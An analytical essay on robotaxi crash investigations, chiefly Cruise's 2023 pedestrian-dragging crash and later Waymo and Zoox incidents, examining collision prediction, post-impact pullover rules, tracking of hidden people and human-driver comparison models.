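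That makes it hard to accept the conclusion in Exponent's summary that the second collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the first. The summary cites calculations of stopping distance, but Exponent's own speeds and times imply the opposite. A later Cruise blog post went further and said that the company's car "unavoidably struck her." *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024), a second paper on the crash, states in its abstract that the robotaxi had several possible ways to avoid hitting her.

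One of these precautions was to stop accelerating. If the robotaxi had held its speed at 15 mph from the moment the pedestrian stopped in the Nissan's lane, it would have been about 10 meters away when she landed, instead of 6.55. It would have needed less than 3 meters to stop at 8 m/s², so the software and brakes would have had about 1.1 seconds to respond instead of 0.28. This precaution doesn't depend on predicting a collision because, as Koopman points out, she might have noticed the Nissan and run back across the robotaxi's lane.

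### Exponent's comparison with a human driver

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It assumed that drivers typically need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and that braking to a stop takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Stopping would therefore have taken at least 3.1 seconds, but only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts.

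If that is how Exponent compared the figures, the comparison is too pessimistic. The robotaxi took 2.9 seconds to reach her at nearly full speed. A car braking steadily to a stop covers half the distance it would have covered at its initial speed in the same time, so it can stop short of her even if response and braking together take longer than 2.9 seconds. A driver doing 17.6 mph who responded in 2 seconds would have traveled about 16 meters before braking and between 4 and 5 meters while braking, stopping roughly 3 meters short of her. A driver could have taken up to about 2.4 seconds to respond and still stopped in time, which is well inside Exponent's range.

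Some drivers would therefore have avoided her and others would not. Exponent also acknowledged that some would have seen the first impact as a reason to act, while glare or the windshield pillar might have kept others from noticing it. These are good reasons to excuse a person, but they apply poorly to a car whose camera had recorded the collision and whose sensors had tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle until then.

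Koopman complains that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. When the robotaxi accelerates toward a pedestrian, Exponent treats it as precise enough to predict that she'll be gone in time. But Exponent compares it with a human driver who could not have reacted fast enough when it fails to foresee a collision between two objects it is tracking. This criticism is fair. If a developer justifies confident driving by the car's superior sensors and reactions, the car should be held to those abilities when something goes wrong in the next lane.

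### The "insane hypothetical"

The day after the crash, officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise how its car anticipated collisions between other road users, such as the one the night before. In messages after the meeting, Alicia Fenrick, the company's deputy general counsel, called the officials "a little unrealistic" for expecting the car to predict a hit-and-run and brake accordingly. Prashanthi Raman, its vice president of global government affairs, replied that the officials tended to ask "insane hypotheticals," and Fenrick agreed, according to Luu.

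Koopman attributes the phrase to Cruise staff, but it came from two executives who worked on legal and government matters. Their private messages, sent after a tense meeting, are weak evidence of what Cruise's engineers had considered during design.

Fenrick had prepared a more careful version for a meeting with NHTSA. She planned to say that it would not be reasonable to expect the Nissan to speed up and hit the pedestrian, and the pedestrian then to flip over the car and land in the robotaxi's lane. But the robotaxi needed to predict only that the Nissan might hit the pedestrian and that she might then end up nearby. Fenrick's argument is persuasive because it combines several unlikely events, including the flip, and each one makes the whole sequence less probable.

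Koopman replies that the sequence did happen, and that calling it unreasonable won't prevent similar crashes. This is a weak argument about foreseeability, since unforeseeable things also happen. His better argument is that the software already had the evidence it needed. A pedestrian had stopped in a traffic lane, a car was approaching her, and their predicted paths met. Cruise's executives treated the unpredictability of a collision in the next lane as an excuse, but Koopman argues that the outcome of such a collision is inherently hard to predict and that this is a reason for caution.

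### Joint prediction before October 2023

Methods that predict the movements of several road users together were available before the crash. *Scene Transformer*, which researchers at Google and Waymo published in 2021, forecasts the movements of all road users in a scene together. Waymo's public motion dataset of the same year came with a contest for predicting the movements of pairs of interacting road users. In principle, any such model can represent a future in which a car and a pedestrian occupy the same place at the same time.

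In practice, a joint model might have made this gap worse. One measure in Waymo's contest penalized entries whose predicted paths overlapped, because overlapping forecasts are usually mistakes. Training on recorded traffic, which contains very few collisions, also discourages models from predicting them.

Suppose separate forecasts give the Nissan a 10 percent chance of not braking and the woman a 50 percent chance of staying where she is. Multiplying them gives a 5 percent chance of a collision, enough to justify slowing down. A joint model that has learned how reliably drivers stop for pedestrians might put the chance at one in 100,000, too low for the planner to act on. The joint model would be less useful in this case, even though it would be more accurate over thousands of ordinary crossings.

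A simple geometric check would have been more reliable. The software already compared its own planned path with each road user's predicted path, and it could also have compared the predicted paths with one another. Fifty road users make 1,225 pairs, but most are too far apart to matter, so the check would have needed little computation.

The collision also became more certain as the Nissan approached the pedestrian. At 21.7 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 6.7 meters to stop, a distance it covers in 0.7 seconds without braking. By 3.6 seconds before the robotaxi's impact, the Nissan could no longer stop before reaching her. It could still have swerved, and she could have jumped clear, but a cautious planner would not have relied on either. At that point, the robotaxi could have stopped in time by braking at about 1 m/s².

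Predicting where she would go next is much harder. Prediction models are trained on data that shows pedestrians walking and running, with almost no examples of people thrown from the hood of a car. Accident investigators have long used formulas that relate a car's speed to how far it throws a pedestrian, but these mostly describe a throw straight ahead. The woman's path depended on how the Nissan's driver steered while she was on the car, and no method available in 2023 could have calculated in advance where she would land.

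A written rule that a struck person may land in any adjacent lane would have been enough to make the robotaxi brake, even if it could not predict exactly where the person would land. A planner could also have applied limits on how far and how fast the person might travel, and engineers could have simulated such collisions to train or test the software. The published methods could therefore represent the first part of the gap, and a crude rule could have covered the second.

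### Later cases of people and vehicles thrown toward robotaxis

A similar crash killed a man in Dallas on August 7, 2026. Police said a vehicle hit him as he crossed Maple Avenue outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo robotaxi traveling the other way, according to Fox 4's *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (2026). CBS News' headline, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), gives the same order of events. Axios wrote that the Waymo struck him, but the more detailed accounts suggest that he struck the Waymo.

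According to Waymo's figures, reported in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026), its robotaxi was driving much more cautiously than Cruise's. It was traveling at about 24 mph when it detected a man roughly 46 meters ahead on the opposite side of the road, and it began to slow in case he crossed into its lane. An SUV doing about 35 mph then hit him from behind and threw him about 9 meters. The Waymo had slowed to 5 mph by then, and he hit its left rear side. Police found nobody at fault.

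Slowing from 24 to 5 mph over 46 meters requires braking at only about 1.2 m/s². At 5 mph, a car braking hard can stop in about a third of a meter once its brakes take hold. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that its software predicted the SUV's collision. The car slowed for a more ordinary reason, but its low speed also shortened the distance it needed to stop when the collision happened.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to Cruise, because slowing was less obviously necessary in San Francisco. The man in Dallas might have been about to enter the robotaxi's lane, while the woman in San Francisco had just left it. But she had stopped in the middle of a street with traffic coming from both directions, and a driver passing someone there would normally slow down.

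Two crashes in July 2026 had a similar structure. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's account of one in Miami Beach, where a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a Waymo that had already stopped for the car. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes the other, in Los Angeles, where the car crossed the centerline after hitting the pedestrian and struck the front left corner of a Waymo head-on or nearly so. A rule based only on where the pedestrian might go would not have covered the danger in Los Angeles, because a vehicle that hits somebody may also change direction.

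### Whether Cruise could have modeled the collision

To fill the gap, the robotaxi needed only to account for the possibility that a nearby vehicle could hit a person and send them into its path, without details such as the Nissan's acceleration, its driver's swerve or the woman's tumble over the roof.

The crashes of 2026 can't show that this risk was known in 2023, but ordinary accident statistics give a rough idea of how common it was. American drivers injure or kill about 75,000 pedestrians a year. If one in 100 of those people landed in front of another moving vehicle, it would happen about twice a day. The one-in-100 figure is only an assumption, and the true share could be several times higher or lower. Still, police officers, paramedics and most drivers know that a second car can hit somebody whom the first has knocked down.

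Cruise was very unlikely to encounter this kind of event in its own driving. If it happens twice a day across about 3 trillion miles of driving a year, it happens about once in 4 billion miles. A fleet that had driven 5 million miles would have had about a 1 in 800 chance of encountering it, or perhaps 1 in 100 if such crashes are several times as common in cities. This supports Cruise's claim that the event was extremely rare. But its rarity doesn't make the behavior unknown, because the test for whether a behavior was known also includes public records and common experience.

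The gap also passes the expressible test, because the software had both predicted paths and could have compared them without a new prediction method. Cruise could not have forecast exactly where the woman would land, but it only needed to forecast that she might land in the next lane.

Whether the car could have used such a forecast depends on how early it acted. Other cars often approach pedestrians in crosswalks and nearly always stop, so a robotaxi that braked hard each time would be intolerable to ride in. Easing off would cause little delay. If a robotaxi met 20 such scenes a day and lost two seconds in each, its passengers would lose a total of 40 seconds a day.

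Once the Nissan had actually hit her, a false alarm was no longer the main concern. Software might sometimes mistake a person leaning into a parked car or loading its trunk for a collision. Requiring that the car be moving toward the person at more than, say, 10 mph would eliminate most of these errors. The rest would cause only gentle braking, since the robotaxi had time to stop at 1.5 m/s².

So the gap passes all three tests, though less easily than the one in Tempe. People regularly crossed in front of Uber's test cars, and the company trained its operators to expect it. Cruise's omission is easier to understand, because the company would have had to think of a collision its cars had probably never encountered, then decide that it deserved attention ahead of many more common problems. But a much simpler behavior, slowing down near a person stranded in traffic, would have removed most of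 the danger even if no one had thought of the collision.

### NHTSA's inquiry into Cruise's caution near pedestrians

On October 16, 2023, two weeks after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians in the road. The first part of the crash had raised a similar question. NHTSA was responding to two crash reports and to two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

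NHTSA closed its investigation on January 14, 2025, without answering that question. According to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2025), it closed the case because Cruise had recalled its software and no longer had any cars on the road. The recall addressed only what the cars did after a collision. In it, Cruise announced no change to how its software anticipated collisions between other road users.

According to NHTSA, Cruise had identified 1,113 reports involving a conflict with a pedestrian, five of which were collisions and three of which caused injury. Quinn Emanuel had described the October crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles of driving by Cruise's cars. NHTSA gave no dates for the three injuries, so it is unclear whether the two accounts conflict.

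The agency also noted that the Cruise car "took avoiding action" in all five collisions. In the October crash, that action began a quarter of a second before impact and reduced the car's speed by half a mile per hour.

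## A car that moves again after a collision

After an impact, a driving system has to determine what the car hit, where that person or object is now, and whether it is safer to move or stay put. This is usually easy if the car has hit another car, which is large and remains in view. But a person can end up under the bumper or against a wheel, where a robotaxi's outward-facing sensors have little or no view.

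It may have been hard to predict that the Nissan would throw the woman in front of the Cruise robotaxi. Once the robotaxi had run over her and stopped, its software needed to predict only that she was probably still there, which was much simpler.

### From contact to rest

These times come from Exponent's analysis, which Cruise released, and from the timeline that Koopman assembled from it.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
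|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits her, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote operators in Arizona connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The software registers a fault because one wheel has turned by a different amount from the others |
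| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car stopped for a twentieth of a second, then moved about 20 feet in seven seconds. It averaged 2 mph and peaked at 7.7 mph.

The car stopped because Cruise's software, which continuously checked the car's hardware and software for malfunctions, treated the mismatched wheel as one. A camera on the left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

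Exponent calls this final stop "immediate," but Koopman points out that it fits a milder response in Cruise's manual, in which the car slows gradually. The timing supports him, since the car took three seconds to stop after registering the fault, and braking at 7 m/s² from 7.7 mph takes half a second. Without the fault, it might have continued for up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over.

### Why the software chose to move

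According to the recall filing Cruise submitted a month later, the software's response to a collision depended on who or what was involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The car stayed where it was after some collisions and pulled over after many others.

The software cautiously treated anything it hit, other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object, as a possible person, even if it could not identify the object. So the car's reason for driving on was not that it mistook the woman for debris.

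The collision system misjudged where the woman was. It located an impact by looking up the objects that the car had been tracking just before it. The woman was lying close in front of the car, mostly hidden from the lidars that the system relied on, with only one raised leg, bent out toward the next lane, in their view. The resulting track put her beside the car, so the system recorded a side impact, which it ranked as less severe than a frontal one. It therefore selected what Cruise called an "outermost lane stop" instead of an emergency stop.

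Even that choice should have left the car in place, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the software's map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop. Koopman replies that maps will always contain errors and that a safe system has to tolerate them.

Exponent concluded that the intermittent classification of the woman played no part in the pullover, since the software treated every small object like a pedestrian anyway. This is true of how the software labeled her, but it overlooks that the software lost track of her a few meters from the car's bumper, just before the car hit something. The car still moved again after the collision.

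Correcting the car's misclassification of the collision as a side impact would have prevented the dragging, and correcting the map probably would have too, but neither would have made the rule safe. A person hit by the side of a car can fall next to it with an arm or a leg in front of the rear wheel, so pulling over might have injured her just as badly even if the car really had hit her with its side.

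### The case for pulling over

A driving system that can't continue its trip tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, often by pulling over. Despite the name, Koopman notes, the engineering document that defines the term requires only a stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the least risky option available.

There are good reasons to leave the lane after a minor collision, since a car stopped there can cause another crash and hold up buses and ambulances. Human drivers who have scraped bumpers usually pull over too, after checking that nobody is hurt.

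The trade publication Smart Cities Dive reported that Cruise had also faced complaints about stranded cars and interference with emergency vehicles almost since its service began in 2022. Koopman suspects that this criticism pushed the company toward a design that cleared the road quickly. That is plausible but remains a guess, because the public version of Exponent's report leaves out Cruise's justification for its pullover rules.

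Regulators still want robotaxis out of the way. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new requirements for licensing and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders. Staying put can also be dangerous, so a rule that a car must never move without permission would be a bad one in some situations. On November 17, 2026, a Waymo car became stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego and reversed through a lowered gate arm to get clear, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*.

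These reasons were all weak in San Francisco. The robotaxi was in the outermost lane of a street with a 25 mph limit, with a bike lane behind flexible posts on its right, so moving would have had almost no benefit.

### Waiting for a remote operator

The car could have stayed stopped until a person had checked the scene. Koopman argues that "a brief wait for remote assistance seems justified" regardless of public pressure to keep traffic moving.

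Suppose that a robotaxi has hit something that may be a person, has stopped on a city street and can't tell where that person is. If it waits, let $p_c$ be the chance that another vehicle hits it in the meantime and $s$ the chance that such a crash causes a serious injury. If it moves, let $p_u$ be the chance that somebody is under it or against it and $d$ the chance that moving seriously worsens that person's injuries. Waiting is safer if

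$$p_c \, s < p_u \, d$$

These values are made up, but they favor moving. If one 30-second stop in 10,000 leads to a crash, and one such crash in 20 causes a serious injury, the left side is 1 in 200,000. If only one initial collision in 100 leaves a person under the car, and moving makes the harm much worse in half of those cases, the right side is 1 in 200, a thousand times as high.

With these values, moving would be better only if the chance that someone was under the car were below 1 in 100,000. Even a ten-minute wait, with 20 times the exposure to traffic, would carry a fiftieth of the risk of moving. The delay to other people is also small. Ten people stuck behind the car for 30 seconds would lose five minutes in total.

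On a freeway, moving after a collision could be safer than staying put, because a stopped car is in much more danger there and whatever the robotaxi hit is far less likely to be a pedestrian. The software should therefore weigh the type of road and what the car may have hit, as Cruise's rule partly did. The mistake was to let an uncertain estimate of the impact's location determine whether the car moved.

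The car would not have had to wait long for the operators, who connected within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after it first stopped. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one operator saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and the bumps were audible, while another saw the car already pulling over. These notes are secondhand, because Quinn Emanuel never managed to interview either operator.

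A remote operator could still have made the wrong choice. While preparing to brief NHTSA, a Cruise manager planned to explain that remote assistance had classed the crash as a minor collision, for which a pullover was permissible. This can't be why the car moved, since the car began moving before anyone had connected. But if the operators did class the crash as minor, they might have approved the pullover had the car waited for them. It is safer for the car to stay still unless an operator has confirmed that nobody is near the wheels.

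### Remembering people who disappear from view

Tracking software normally drops an object after the sensors have failed to detect it for a short time, because sensors produce false detections. If the software kept them all, the car would soon be braking for people who aren't there. But a person hidden by the car's own hood is still there, so the software needs some way to distinguish hidden people from false detections.

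It can do this partly by elimination. A person who was just in front of the car can't have gone far in two seconds. If the sensors have a clear view of most places she could have reached and don't detect her in any of them, she is probably in one of the places they can't see. Suppose that the software initially puts the chance that she is under the car at $u$, and that the sensors miss a person in open view with probability $m$. Once they have failed to find her, the chance that she is under the car becomes

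$$\frac{u}{u + (1-u)\,m}$$

If $u$ is 10 percent and $m$ is 5 percent, the result is 69 percent. Cruise's sensors had already had trouble tracking the woman while she was in plain view on the Nissan, so 5 percent may be too low. If the sensors missed a person in plain view 30 percent of the time, the result would still be 27 percent, far above the level at which waiting becomes the safer choice.

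The calculation leaves out other places where the sensors could miss the pedestrian, such as the far side of the Nissan. It also doesn't determine how long the software should keep her in memory. After a collision, though, a stopped car's software could do so until the sensors detect her elsewhere or an operator has checked.

### Whether Cruise could have modeled a person under the car

To keep the car still, its model needed only to include the possibility that a person it may have just hit, and could no longer locate, was under it or against it.

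People knew long before 2023 that a pedestrian could be trapped under a car after a collision. Firefighters train to lift vehicles off people, and drivers understand that someone who has gone under the front of a car is still there. Cruise's engineers had also written software that treated an unidentified object as a possible person after a collision, so they had clearly considered that the car might hit someone.

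It was also easy to express. The software could already keep the car stationary, and it needed only a rule to do so whenever it had lost track of a nearby pedestrian around the time of an impact. The rule doesn't require better sensors or a prediction of how a body tumbles.

A false alarm here keeps an already stopped car in place for a while after it hits, say, a trash can, and involves no hard braking. If a robotaxi had such a collision once every 50,000 miles and waited five minutes each time, a fleet that drove 5 million miles would lose about eight hours out of some 300,000 hours of driving. Potholes and other jolts that resemble impacts matter little, because the rule applies only to starting again after a stop.

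The gap therefore passes all three tests, and more easily than the failure to anticipate the Nissan's collision. Comparison with a human driver supports this conclusion. Exponent, which otherwise judged the robotaxi favorably, accepted that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and found out what had happened before driving on.

### Recall 23E-086

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix for detecting people close to or underneath the car. Vogt and West, the company's top executives, decided the data did not justify a grounding. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case."

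On October 26, Cruise determined that its collision software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It paused its driverless fleet that day. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permit two days earlier, in a dispute over whether the company had disclosed the dragging.

At that rate, a fleet with 5 million miles had between a 5 and a 39 percent chance of at least one such event. Waymo (2026) reports 270 million autonomous miles, over which the same defect would cause about 3 to 27 such events on average. Cruise's estimate is also well above any plausible rate at which other cars throw pedestrians into a robotaxi's path. The defect could presumably also matter in other cases, such as when somebody trips and falls in front of the car.

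Cruise's recall, 23E-086, covered 950 copies of the driverless software, going back to October 2021. Cruise wrote that with the updated collision system the car "would have remained stationary" on October 2. It did not explain whether the update located impacts better, kept a record of pedestrians after losing track of them, or made the car pull over less often. If the update only located impacts better, the pull-over rule would have remained as dangerous as before in a true side impact.

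Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it before driverless service resumed. But NHTSA noted that the company had ceased operations by January 2025, so there is no record of how well the update worked in driverless service.

### A fallen scooter rider beside a Zoox

On May 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi braked at a San Francisco intersection to yield to other traffic. A person on an electric scooter ran into it at low speed and fell to the ground next to it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision.

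Accounts differ on what the car did next. Carrier Management relayed the company's statement that the car began to move and then stopped. Engadget's *Zoox issues another software recall for its robotaxis* reports that the car stopped only after completing its turn. If Engadget is right, the car drove several meters away from an injured person without reacting, and the rider avoided the wheels only by luck.

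Zoox traced the problem to speeds below 0.5 m/s, about 1 mph. When the car was stopped or barely moving, its software could lose track of a person lying in certain spots beside it, and the car could then drive off. Zoox argues in the filing that higher speeds are safe, partly because losing track of someone is very unlikely while the car is moving, and partly because a separate system detects impacts and notifies remote staff.

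The second reason is puzzling, since the scooter had hit the car. Perhaps the impact was too gentle for the separate system to detect, or the system did notify the staff but nothing held the car in place until they responded. Zoox did not say which. A notification alone would not have helped the woman in San Francisco either, because Cruise's operators connected while the car was already dragging her.

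Zoox paused its driverless cars, had a software update ready within a week and installed it on the cars it was using by May 21. The recall covered 270 vehicles. The recall describes the remedy only as software that addresses the issue, but Carrier Management adds that the update improves tracking of nearby pedestrians and prevents the car from moving when someone is close. The second change is the more valuable one if it also applies to people the car has recently lost track of, but if the car has to detect them at that moment, the change won't help when tracking fails.

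### A cat under a Waymo

On the night of October 27, 2025, a Waymo car stopped on 16th Street in San Francisco to pick up passengers, and a well-known neighborhood cat called KitKat walked underneath it. A woman crouched by the front of the car to coax him out. When she moved back, the car pulled away, and a rear wheel fatally injured him.

Waymo first said that the cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away." Security footage obtained by Mission Local (2025) shows that he had been under the car for about 25 seconds. A Waymo spokeswoman told The New York Times (*How Kit Kat Was Killed*, 2025) that the cars have no sensors underneath, and that human drivers can't see under their cars either.

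This death resembles the Cruise crash because a living thing went under the car, out of the sensors' view, and the car then drove off. But no collision came before the fatal movement, so the car had no impact to respond to. In an earlier article by Mission Local (2025), Missy Cummings, who heads George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, said these cars lack "object permanence," the understanding that a hidden object still exists. She called the death entirely foreseeable.

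Cummings overstates her case when she adds that the cars have no memory, because any tracking software records recent positions. The important question is whether it keeps that record after an object has gone under the car. She thinks the Waymo almost certainly detected the cat in front of it. That is likely, since two witnesses saw him there for several seconds, but Waymo has not released the car's data, so the car may have failed to detect him.

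The woman's crouching was a second clue. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo who specializes in vehicle technology, told The New York Times that Waymo's cars predict people's movements well, but that this one probably could not work out what her crouching meant. Interpreting such behavior in general is hard, but a cruder rule would not require it. If somebody crouched against a stopped car, the car would wait and ask a remote operator to look. There would be false alarms when people crouched to tie their shoes or pick up a dropped phone, but each would delay one pickup by perhaps half a minute.

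A human driver might have killed the cat too, but an attentive one seems less likely to have driven off the moment a stranger stopped looking under the car. The woman had no quick way to warn anyone, because the official option for people outside a Waymo was to scan a code and find contact details on a web page.

### Whether the lesson passed between companies

Cummings told Mission Local that Waymo had not paid enough attention to the Cruise crash. The evidence for this is mixed. Scott Moura, an engineering professor at Berkeley, also linked the two events, pointing to the lack of sensors under the cars, but experts told Mission Local that such sensors would quickly get dirty and stop working. Waymo may have rejected them for that reason. Software that remembers people and animals after they are hidden from view would avoid the problem of dirty sensors, but Waymo has not disclosed whether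 its cars have it. Cummings also asked whether the car had detected that it hit the cat and alerted a remote operator. Waymo did not answer Mission Local's further questions.

Zoox's recalled software dates from August 2024, nine months after Cruise's filing, but it could still drive the car away from a person lying beside it. Zoox did have an impact detector connected to remote staff, roughly what was needed in the Cruise crash. It may have built the detector because of Cruise or for its own reasons.

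Cruise's filing also failed to state the broader lesson, that a car should not start moving when it has lost track of a person close by. It describes a collision system that made the car pull over when it should not have. Engineers at a company whose cars used a different system could read the filing and honestly conclude that their cars did not have this defect.

Exponent's report gives much more detail, but the technology-law center Stanford CIS (2024) noted that it is heavily redacted. The redactions remove nearly all of the section on how the software interpreted the scene after the impact, which is the part another developer would most need.

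## People not yet visible: children, cyclists and opening doors

The woman trapped under the Cruise robotaxi had been in view until just before the car hit her, but a child who runs out from between parked cars may not come into view until it is too late to stop.

A driving system can allow for a child it has not yet detected. It can place hypothetical pedestrians at the edges of its sensors' view, or slow down where the surroundings make hidden people likely. The gap arises when a behavior model covers detected road users but gives too little weight to those who are likely to be present but hidden.

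### A school drop-off in Santa Monica

Shortly before 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Now empty, it turned left onto 24th Street and drove north past five vehicles waiting in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the fifth vehicle on the curb side, went around its front and hurried across the street from behind a Chevrolet Suburban, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The robotaxi, traveling at 17 mph, braked and hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

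The girl came from the car's left, so she had almost finished crossing in front of it. If the car had arrived a fraction of a second later, it might have missed her even without stopping.

After the impact, the car stayed in its lane until a remote operator directed it to the curb, as the Cruise robotaxi should have done.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB, citing video from a school camera and from the car, describes a queue at a stop sign. Double-parking is a stronger sign than a queue that somebody may be getting out, though parents dropping off children outside a school may well let them out of a queue too.

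The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 meters) earlier. A car leaving the zone at 15 mph and accelerating gently, at 1 m/s², would reach 17 mph in about 6 meters. The robotaxi may therefore have sped up because the limit rose, although the NTSB has not published its speed inside the zone.

NHTSA opened its investigation on January 28. It is examining the car's caution around children, how Waymo's cars behave in and near school zones, whether they keep to speed limits there, and what this car did after the impact. The NTSB released its preliminary account on March 3 without a probable cause. Neither agency appears to have published findings by early December 2026. In November, NHTSA opened a separate query into Waymo's recall over school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus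 Safety Violations* (2026).

### Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. The company said a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The second figure comes from NIEON, a model of a non-impaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. The model combines a response time with a typical human evasive maneuver.

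Older methods assumed fixed response times for drivers, such as 0.7 seconds for an expected event and 1.5 for a surprise. Engström, Liu and colleagues argue in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022) that fixed times ignore how much responses depend on the situation. In studies of drivers responding to a braking car ahead, average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the gap between the cars explained most of the variation.

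In the Waymo researchers' framework, a driver's response time starts when surprising evidence contradicts the driver's belief about what will happen next. As the evidence accumulates, the belief changes, and the driver brakes or swerves once the change is large enough. People mark where the surprising evidence begins and ends in recordings of real crashes and near crashes. A statistical model fitted to those cases then estimates the response time for a new one.

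*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes how Waymo uses the result. In the simulation, the modeled human driver has the same position and speed as the Waymo when the conflict begins. After its response time, the modeled driver brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², with or without swerving. The study tested 16 conflicts based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions, and the modeled driver prevented 10.

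NIEON is a demanding benchmark for reactions because it models a driver who never looks away from the road or loses attention, as every human driver sometimes does (Waymo, 2022). Human drivers also often speed near schools. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit where many humans do not, and that a faster car would have hit the girl much harder (KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*).

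### What the comparison takes for granted

Koopman's objection to this comparison is that a careful driver might not have been going 17 mph in the first place.

Waymo's own research confirms that the comparison leaves this out. Scanlon and colleagues write that the model "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the driving system under test. They separate collision avoidance (urgent braking or steering) from conflict avoidance, which includes obeying the speed limit and "managing occlusions," or blocked views. NIEON tests only collision avoidance. That is a reasonable way to isolate reactions, and the researchers are open about it. Waymo's post about the crash was less clear, because a reader could easily take "this same situation" to mean the same street on the same morning, without realizing that the model also started at the same speed as the car.

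The theory behind NIEON also fits Koopman's argument. If surprise depends on what a driver already believes, a driver who expects children to run out near a school will be less surprised when one does. Engström and colleagues give the example of a driver who expects the car ahead to stop at a red light and so slows down early, without needing an emergency response.

Koopman accepts that models like NIEON are useful and acknowledges that outsiders don't know whether the car had already slowed because of the children. He assumes it hadn't, because a company telling the most favorable story would have mentioned slowing. His inference is plausible, but the company's silence is weak evidence, and NHTSA can get the data.

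In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, Reference Driver (ReD), which it says can also represent how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts. That could in principle answer Koopman's objection. But the research behind it, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), evaluated the model on three conflicts between vehicles, such as an oncoming car swerving into the driver's lane, and none involved a hidden pedestrian. ReD can't establish what a careful driver would have done in Santa Monica until somebody validates it on that kind of case.

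### The speed from which a car can stop

A car traveling at speed $v$ that takes $t$ seconds to respond and then brakes at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Solving for $v$ gives the highest speed from which it can stop within $d$:

$$v = -at + \sqrt{(at)^2 + 2ad}$$

A car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay can stop within 8 meters from about 19 mph. To stop within 5 meters, it can be going no faster than about 15 mph.

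Waymo did not report how far away the girl was when she appeared, but the speeds it reported allow an estimate. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph at 7 m/s² takes about 3.6 meters, and the car would have travelled another 2.3 meters during the delay, so she was about 5.9 meters ahead. The formula gives a safe speed of 16 mph for that distance, so the robotaxi was only about 1 mph too fast to stop before reaching her. At 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier, it would have stopped with 0.7 meters to spare.

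If the car took longer than 0.3 seconds to respond, she must have been farther away, but the shortfall is still about 1 mph.

Under the same assumptions, the modeled human hits her at 14 mph if the human's total delay is about 0.6 seconds, twice the car's. A driver with that delay could still have stopped in time from 13 mph. This supports Koopman, because a modest reduction in speed would have made up for the slower reactions.

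According to the calculation, the robotaxi's moderate speed protected the girl more than its quick reactions did, which is a better defense of the car than the one Waymo published. At the legal limit of 25 mph, the robotaxi would have hit her at about 21 mph despite its fast response, and the modeled human would have hit her before starting to brake. Waymo would deserve more credit if the software had kept the speed low because of the children, but the speed was low because the car was still accelerating away from a turn and a 15 mph zone.

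### What slowing down costs

The next table uses the same delay and braking rate. The last column gives the time a car takes to drive 200 meters, about two short blocks.

| Speed (mph) | Distance needed to stop (meters) | Time to drive 200 meters (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.3 | 18 |
| 17 | 6.4 | 26 |
| 15 | 5.2 | 30 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 45 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 89 |

Driving past a school at 15 mph instead of 25 adds 12 seconds over two blocks, and slowing to 10 mph adds less than half a minute. Few passengers would mind either delay during drop-off.

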